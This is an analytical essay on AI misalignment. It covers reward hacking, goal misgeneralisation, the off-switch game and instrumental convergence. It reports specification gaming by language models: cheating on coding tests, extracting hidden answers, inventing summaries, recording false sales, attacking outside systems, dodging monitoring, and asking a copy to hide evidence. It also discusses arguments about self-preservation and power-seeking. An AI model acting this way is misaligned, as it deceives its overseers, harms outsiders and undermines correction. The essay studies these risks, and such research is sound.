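One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse combination of rooms above a better one, though the robot may neglect the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Intuitively, a proxy can leave things out as long as together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

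This hopeful result depends on the robot choosing among a finite number of policies. If it can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally. This is because randomising allows very fine comparisons. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree about which policy is best and which is worst, but a third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy, and otherwise the worst, on one measure and a 40% chance on the other. The two measures will then disagree about whether the third policy is better than a 50% chance of the best. Skalse and colleagues showed that considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help.

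They admit that the definition is very strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some bizarre policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although nobody would worry about the robot stumbling on it. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. They also noted that nobody had rigorously shown that even slight misspecification could be catastrophic.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some existing base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves people worse off than the base policy did. This seems closer to what people fear, and it defines hacking by the results of optimisation.

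### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far this can go before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a GPT-3-type language model against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

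The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

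where α and β depend on things like the size of the proxy model. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers arrived at this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage, but the size of the chatbot made little difference. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits its reward more, although the comparison covered only two sizes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might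 not hold once models could.

Later work has extended these results in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted there too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly like

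√min(log M, K)

The limit K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. The formula fitted very well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Because the formula is logarithmic, human feedback seems an inefficient way to make AI safer. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. But these experiments also show that over-optimisation is predictable and that developers can avoid much of it by stopping early. The harm they show is a decline in the quality of answers, which is much less serious than a catastrophe.

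### From worse results to catastrophe

A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but nobody would call it a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose measuring harm against two reference points. The first is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI. The second is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, which is typically far worse because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and have also evolved to suit it. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first towards the second. On this view, a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by undoing what makes the world good for people, though a malicious AI could do worse.

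The same researchers tried to prove when this would happen in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider a very capable agent whose fixed objective depends only on outcomes. To be safe, this objective has to contain a certain amount of information about what people want, and the minimum scales with

(bits needed to pick out one safe outcome) / p

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Dividing by p matters because most outcomes are out of reach, so the objective has to cover a huge number of backups.

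The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective penalises outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. This could cause an enormous blackout. The designers could easily forbid this trick, but they couldn't list every trick in advance. An incompetent agent would be harmless because it probably couldn't get its changes accepted. The paper also proves that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the agent's ability to optimise it is limited by the right amount.

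This result comes closest to the claim people care about, but it makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other. A system that learns one blackout is bad therefore learns nothing about the next. The researchers relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the information needed would still be enormous if all the outcomes in a group tend to be achievable or unachievable together. But a system that has learned from human writing can generalise much more flexibly than this. It might conclude that people dislike blackouts, poisoning and nearly everything else that leaves them dead or helpless.

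### Wouldn't a language model know what people meant?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the cancer example. Goals can easily go badly wrong if programmers must write them into a machine as simple instructions, but he sees no reason to assume a superintelligence would need to receive its goals that way. He builds on a 2023 paper by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that AI agents based on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Such models grasp morality well, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

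Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

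He accepts that some misalignment is likely. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. The factory example partly supports him, since a small error in the weight on safety did almost no harm when the proxy had the right shape.

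The objection seems to refute the cancer story as a prediction of how today's models would interpret a request. But the test is weak evidence, because Thorstad suggested the terrible plan himself. The model only had to recognise that the plan was terrible, and it had no opportunity to act.

The usual reply is that an AI can understand an intention without being motivated to act on it. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI may realise its programmers meant something else, but if its final goal is what they wrote, it has no reason to do what they meant. Con artists, for example, understand what their victims want but use that understanding to deceive them. A better understanding of what people hope to see may even help a model produce work that only looks right.

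This reply is strongest for a system whose goal people wrote before it understood anything. Language models gain understanding first, and later training may only direct them to use it. But that training still relies on a reward, which can be wrong even if the model understands every instruction perfectly. If human raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that is merely convincing, training will reward both. Thorstad's test measured how GPT-4o interprets a badly stated request, not whether its training reward was badly specified.

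Experiments could help decide between the two sides. Researchers could choose tasks where the highest-scoring solution isn't the one the user wants, ask a model which solution the user would want, and then let it do the task as an agent. A model that answers correctly but still games the score understands what the user wants but doesn't act on it. The recorded cases of specification gaming are worth checking for this pattern. If gaming becomes rarer as models understand more, even after heavy training on scores and when they don't suspect a test, Thorstad's optimism would look justified. If it stays common or increases, the reply would look right. My guess is that better understanding removes most of the crude errors and leaves the ones people find hardest to notice.

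### Machines that stay uncertain

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them mainly from what people do. This uncertainty would give the cancer system a reason to ask before giving anyone a tumour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, explores the simple mathematics behind the idea. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 75% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 25% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 on average. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person always decides correctly, the bad plan never goes ahead and the average rises to 7.5. So a robot whose only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences has a reason not to disable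 its off switch.

The incentive gets weaker if people make mistakes. In this example, the robot does better by ignoring the person if it thinks they decide correctly less than 60% of the time. The incentive also gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, asking is worthwhile only if the person is right more than 98% of the time. This would be fine if the confidence were justified, but a robot that has learned the wrong lesson about human preferences could become just as confident and stop listening when people most need it to.

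Learning preferences from behaviour is hard too. People smoke, procrastinate and lose at chess, so a machine needs some theory of human error to avoid inferring that they want these outcomes. People also disagree, so someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support to a related remedy, which is to keep correcting the proxy. In the factory example, people would reward output until x reaches 50 and then change the target. They proved that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't needlessly waste goods the proxy leaves out, and if it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If the robot may be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Gao and colleagues calculated a similar benefit for reward models. Under simplifying assumptions, collecting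 fresh feedback and retraining the reward model k times would add βd log k to the final true score.

Both remedies require people to notice problems in time and still be able to change the machine's goal. Russell's proposal also requires a machine that tracks its uncertainty about human preferences and acts on it. Developers can train a language model to ask questions and sound unsure, but this doesn't show that such uncertainty guides its actions.

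## How trained systems exploit or mislearn their goals

A trained system can exploit a flawed reward, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. It can also learn a goal that fails in new situations, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation can look alike, since both produce a capable system doing the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. Specification gaming scores highly because the reward is flawed, whereas goal misgeneralisation scores poorly and can happen even if the reward was perfect. A better reward would therefore fix specification gaming but might do nothing about goal misgeneralisation.

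### The boat that never finished

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People usually understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

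The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Finishing the course normally could not have earned as much, so the agent had learned to do what OpenAI rewarded.

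Thorstad mentions a similar case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It also suggested training agents to imitate people, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. Both ideas seem sensible for a game that anyone can judge at a glance, but they help less when people can't easily tell good work from cheating.

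### Collecting keys for their own sake

For their main example of a mislearned instrumental goal, Langosco and colleagues built a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key and opened chests along the way did very well.

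For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio, so only half the keys were useful. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves, but it still opened some chests, so the common summary that it collected keys instead of opening chests is a slight overstatement.

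One likely reason is that the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards, which made a goal about keys easier to learn. Training also did little to correct the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why with a version of the same maze. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them earlier than it should but still opens chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours and earns less reward than an agent with the intended goal. If training includes only levels with few keys, the two agents earn nearly the same reward, so even a reward that is always correct can fail to distinguish between their goals.

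The same thing happens with other goals. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to pick up shields because they helped against monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. Evolution may have had a similar effect on people, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

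### A wrong goal or no goal?

An agent that does badly in a new place may simply be lost. To show that an agent was competently pursuing something else, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of its path τ through a small grid. On the "agent" explanation, it was pursuing some goal R. The probability of the path is then an average over the possible goals, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

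p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

The "device" explanation uses the same sum, but over fixed movement rules that serve no goal. If the agent earns little reward and the agent explanation fits its path better than the device explanation does, its goal has misgeneralised. The method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. It gave about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

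This works in a small grid because the researchers could list every possible goal. Nobody can do that for a language model, so claims about what the model is actually pursuing still rely on informal judgement.

Even small agents may lack a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its actions and another that estimated how well things were going. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, where the coin had usually been. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The estimating component had learned something like "get to the wall" and the other component something like "go right", rather than "get the coin".

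### Specification gaming in language models

Language models now game specifications in ordinary work, especially programming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes incidents in realistic software engineering tasks and deals mainly with OpenAI's o3. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted tests by METR and Palisade, another research group, and ran them on five models. It found that o3 gamed the tests by far the most, often when the instructions told it not to. A single AI judge decided what counted as gaming, so the ranking is more informative than any exact rate.

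*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) reports a larger comparison, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and can see that the scoring program checks only the format of the answer. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model invented a summary without mentioning the empty file. In another, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In a third, a customer service bot can send its rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones.

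All the frontier models tested (the most capable ones from the leading companies) gamed their tasks at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

The researchers also tested whether training caused the gaming. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made one model by training the other with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model with this extra training gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. This pattern fits the idea that the models picked up the habit in training, which included a lot of coding, but the researchers could not check this for the frontier models because they had no access to the training tasks.

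Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since some of the untrained models could not make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat at them. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

### How cheating distorts measurement

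By mid-2026, specification gaming was common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. The test involves more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

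| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure probably underestimates its ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overestimates its ability, because a model can find the answer to a programming problem without being able to write the program itself. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the resulting figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. Prompts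 and the wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat in everyday use.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A system that cheats at one task would be more worrying if learning to cheat also led it to do worse things elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model ways to cheat, either through its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked, and tested how it behaved in unrelated situations.

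The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its makers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in programming tasks.

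Outside researchers could not inspect Claude or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They rewarded each model for passing the tests on hard programming problems and left in three known ways to pass without solving the problems. Most of the models learned to cheat, although two did not when they knew of the tricks only from the invented documents.

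The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the most misaligned models in the study misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but nearly all of this came from a test in which it could frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. Some models became worse after training on the invented documents, before they had practised any cheating. In one version of the experiment, the largest model ended up less misaligned than before. Learning to cheat can probably spread to other behaviour, but how far depends on details nobody fully understands.

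Small models may be poor at discovering cheats. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for cheats.

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. They thought this might resemble a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid monitoring. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward this. The version from before this training never made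 an unauthorised attack.

This model's misbehaviour was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. When there was no obvious grader and nothing to gain by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task it was working on. It behaved as if it would do almost anything for a good score on the current task but cared little about what happened afterwards. This could also count as goal misgeneralisation, since its makers wanted it to do the tasks well and it learned to get high scores from the grader. A flawed reward can therefore cause both problems, first by rewarding cheating and then by teaching a goal that leads to new kinds of cheating elsewhere.

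### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the hacking test joined the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

If METR is right, the incident looks much more like the boat race than a bid for power. The agents harmed an outside company for something that mattered only within the test. Qi and colleagues simulated several recent incidents, including this one, and their model made unauthorised attacks in all of them. They tentatively concluded that learning to cheat in training is a plausible cause of such incidents. But they used one Anthropic model that they had trained to cheat, so they showed only that such training would be enough to cause attacks like these. OpenAI's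 agents may have attacked for other reasons, such as an emphasis on persistence in their training or encouragement from each other.

### How much this supports the argument about catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that goals will sometimes misgeneralise, but says that no existing example comes close to the degree an argument for catastrophe requires and that many depend on very simple systems. He expects the problem to shrink as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. An agent trained on only one maze may learn to seek keys, but a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding them would be a mistake, as GPT-4o did when he asked it.

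The point about simple systems was fair for the mazes and coin games, but GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were among the most capable systems of their time. Being able to explain a mistake is also weak protection against making it. In one simulation, the model trained by Qi and colleagues described a target outside the test as real and then attacked it. It understood the situation well enough, but its training had given it a stronger tendency to pursue the score. Qi and colleagues trained the model badly on purpose, so the result shows that a highly capable system can fail to act on what it understands, but not how often this happens after normal training.

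Thorstad's point about scale still seems right. The damage at Hugging Face was nowhere near mass death or lasting loss of human control. The recent incidents also mostly involve specification gaming, whereas his remark was about goal misgeneralisation. A system that pursues only a high score on its current task also has less reason to plan a takeover than one with long-term goals. That short-term focus is less reassuring when tasks last weeks and give the system access to important infrastructure, because it could do a lot of damage within a single task.

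The record therefore supports the claim that capable systems can pursue unintended goals at other people's expense. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so to the point of catastrophe. That claim needs a separate argument about what a more powerful system with such goals would do.

### What reduces the problem

In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These results support Thorstad's view that broad training helps. But the researchers already knew that position was the misleading clue. A developer who didn't know what a model might have mislearned would have to vary the right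 feature by luck, or vary nearly everything.

Instructions reduce specification gaming, but unevenly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular trick available in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed without the instruction. False sales almost disappeared, but cheating on the coding problems fell only slightly. They also tried telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve. Invented summaries then fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%, but this instruction worked less well for coding. In real use, people would not know every possible trick, so they could not write instructions against each one.

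According to The Decoder, a 2025 Anthropic study found that strictly warning a model against cheating during training made its other misbehaviour much worse, while telling it that cheating was allowed greatly reduced that misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning learns to break rules in general, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only that particular cheat. Anthropic calls giving this permission "inoculation prompting" and says it uses the method when training Claude, in case some cheating goes unnoticed. The method limits the consequences of cheating but does not stop it.

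*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it appears only in particular contexts. This happened with the model in the 2025 study after training on human feedback.

AI systems might help to find better remedies. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than human researchers on an alignment task, closing 97% of the measured performance gap. The same agents found ways to game their reward. Their success is encouraging, but much alignment research has no clear score, and researchers would need to be sure that the agents had solved the problem and not just found a way to pass the test. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated, so it deserves some caution.

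### Is it getting worse as systems improve?

The evidence on cheating is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated less on impossible coding problems than any other model in the comparison, though still at rates of 37.5% in one condition and 20% in the other. The models come from different companies and were trained and tested differently, so these results can't establish a trend in either direction.

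It may help to split the rate of gaming into two parts:

P(game) = P(find a way to cheat) × P(use it once found)

More capable models will almost certainly find more ways to cheat, but better training could make them less likely to use the ones they find. Suppose an older model finds a cheat in 10% of tasks and uses it 40% of the time, so it games 4% of tasks. If a newer model finds one in 50% of tasks but uses it only 10% of the time, it games 5% of tasks, even though it is a quarter as likely to use a cheat it finds. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made their cheats easy to find, so their results mainly measure how often models use them. Their tests may miss more complicated cheats that only the best models could discover.

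The most worrying sign of a growing problem would be successive models from the same developer becoming more willing to use obvious cheats, despite clear instructions not to. It would also be a bad sign if they did increasing harm to outsiders for the same small gain in score. Falling rates of cheating on new tasks would be good news, particularly if monitoring of everyday use showed the same decline and models couldn't tell they were being tested. One of the researchers behind *Training a misaligned reward seeker* expects cheating to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

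A fall in detected cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because it suggested OpenAI would notice more serious tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

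This makes clean results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and that may well be correct. But Qi and colleagues found it very hard to identify their model as misaligned using normal tests of behaviour. Models like theirs could help check these tests. Developers could train some models to cheat, mix them with ordinary ones and ask auditors who don't know which is which to pick them out. If auditors could do this reliably, even with highly capable models, falling rates of detected cheating would be much better evidence that the problem was shrinking.

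## Why almost any goal could make power useful

A system with the wrong goal might only be a nuisance, like the boat that went round in circles. People who expect worse from a more capable system usually argue that some things, such as staying switched on and having money, help with nearly every goal. If that's right, people could predict some of what a system would do without knowing its goal.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but it can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. Omohundro (2016) made the same point about a chess-playing robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

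### The lists of useful goals

The chess robot example comes from Omohundro (2008), who called such tendencies "drives". In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro also expected such a robot to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. It would study itself closely first, since a botched change could alter its goals and spoil all those games. He thought trying to forbid self-improvement was hopeless. If designers gave the robot a revulsion to changing its own code, for example, it could build another program to do the forbidden computations.

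Bostrom's 2012 list has five entries: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't call that a drive. Later writers often group most of the list under "power".

Bostrom qualified nearly every entry on his list of goals that would be useful to most agents. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with its goal does. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. New technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it, and an agent whose rivals have already taken everything may have nothing left to acquire.

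But he thought a superintelligence with no serious rivals would want practically unlimited resources. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from other stars to build defences around that planet and computers that would plan how to run it.

### Three different claims

Bostrom's official statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help agents to what agents will probably do. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a third:

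1. Goal realization: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

The claim about goal realization is fairly easy to defend, and can even become trivial, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful, but so are birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

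An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful, since getting something useful can take more effort than it is worth. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He seems only partly right, because greater ability would usually reduce the time needed and the risk of failure, whatever the agent wants. But it would not make hurting people less objectionable to an agent that minds hurting them.

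Knowing that an agent pursues goals also doesn't tell us how much power it would seek. An AI that just asked its owner for a faster computer would be pursuing resources. Many people, like Thorstad, want to be paid every month, but far fewer rob banks for money, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity.

The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, but instrumental convergence is usually stated as only the first. One of Thorstad's examples is the survey by Bales and colleagues, which defines the thesis as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Defenders know they need more than this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states two further premises, that it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent that values power poses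 a catastrophic risk.

### Goals that are soon finished

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery, so the agent has no reason to do either.

In Bostrom's example of a small goal, however, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to check that it had counted correctly. Suppose it is 99% sure of its count after making them, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that cares about nothing else will keep checking and acquiring the means to check.

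A small penalty for each check would stop the agent. If the penalty were equivalent to losing 0.05 percentage points of confidence, the agent would stop after two checks. The milk goal already includes such a penalty, because delay counts against the agent. So a modest goal is safe only if it also makes further effort unattractive once the job is nearly certain to be done.

### Agents that want to stop or change

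If Gallow's agent wants only to end its own existence and can do so immediately, it will not try to preserve itself. This exception is narrow, because few people would pay for a machine with no other goal, and one that wanted to stay off permanently might first disable anyone able to restart it.

Goal preservation has exceptions as well. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press a certain button as often as possible, but pressing it changes what the agent wants. The agent can't get what it wants without giving up its present goal.

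*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues more generally that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but a system that judges plans by its present goal will still usually reject a plan to drop that goal.

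### An agent that cannot trust its successor

A system that cares about its goals has a reason to be wary of self-improvement. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI considering an improved version of itself would be in much the same position as people considering an AI more capable than they are. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling its creator's hardware and, when the creator tries to intervene, destroys it.

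Giving the new system a copy of the old one's goal might not help. If the goal gives each AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the copy will be a more capable competitor for the same steel. The two could share a single score, so that neither could succeed without the other, or the AI could rewrite its own code. Salib thinks the danger remains even then, because the improved version could acquire different goals. In a shorter version of the argument, he adds that this version would not want to change back, because it would want to preserve its new goals.

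He expects the outcome to depend on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. An AI that could improve itself but didn't recognise the danger might go ahead recklessly. One that recognised the danger but couldn't solve alignment would hold back. An AI with all three abilities would have no reason to wait.

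Salib thinks AIs at roughly human level are most likely to hold back from improving themselves, because people can already see the danger but find alignment hard. He predicts that progress would then plateau for a while, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition could still push AIs to improve against their own preferences, but he cites work in algorithmic game theory suggesting that they could cooperate more easily than people can.

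The argument gives a good reason to doubt that every capable system would rush to improve itself. It is weaker for improvements that barely affect the system's goals, such as running the same program on faster processors. A simple goal may also be easier to pass on intact than a complicated one, so the paperclip maximiser might risk less by improving itself than a system with humanlike values would. As Salib acknowledges, people can also keep improving AI whatever the AI would prefer.

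Salib's argument that an AI might not improve itself relies on two other entries in Bostrom's list, self-preservation and goal preservation. An AI would fear its successor only if it wanted to survive or keep its goals.

### What random desires would favour

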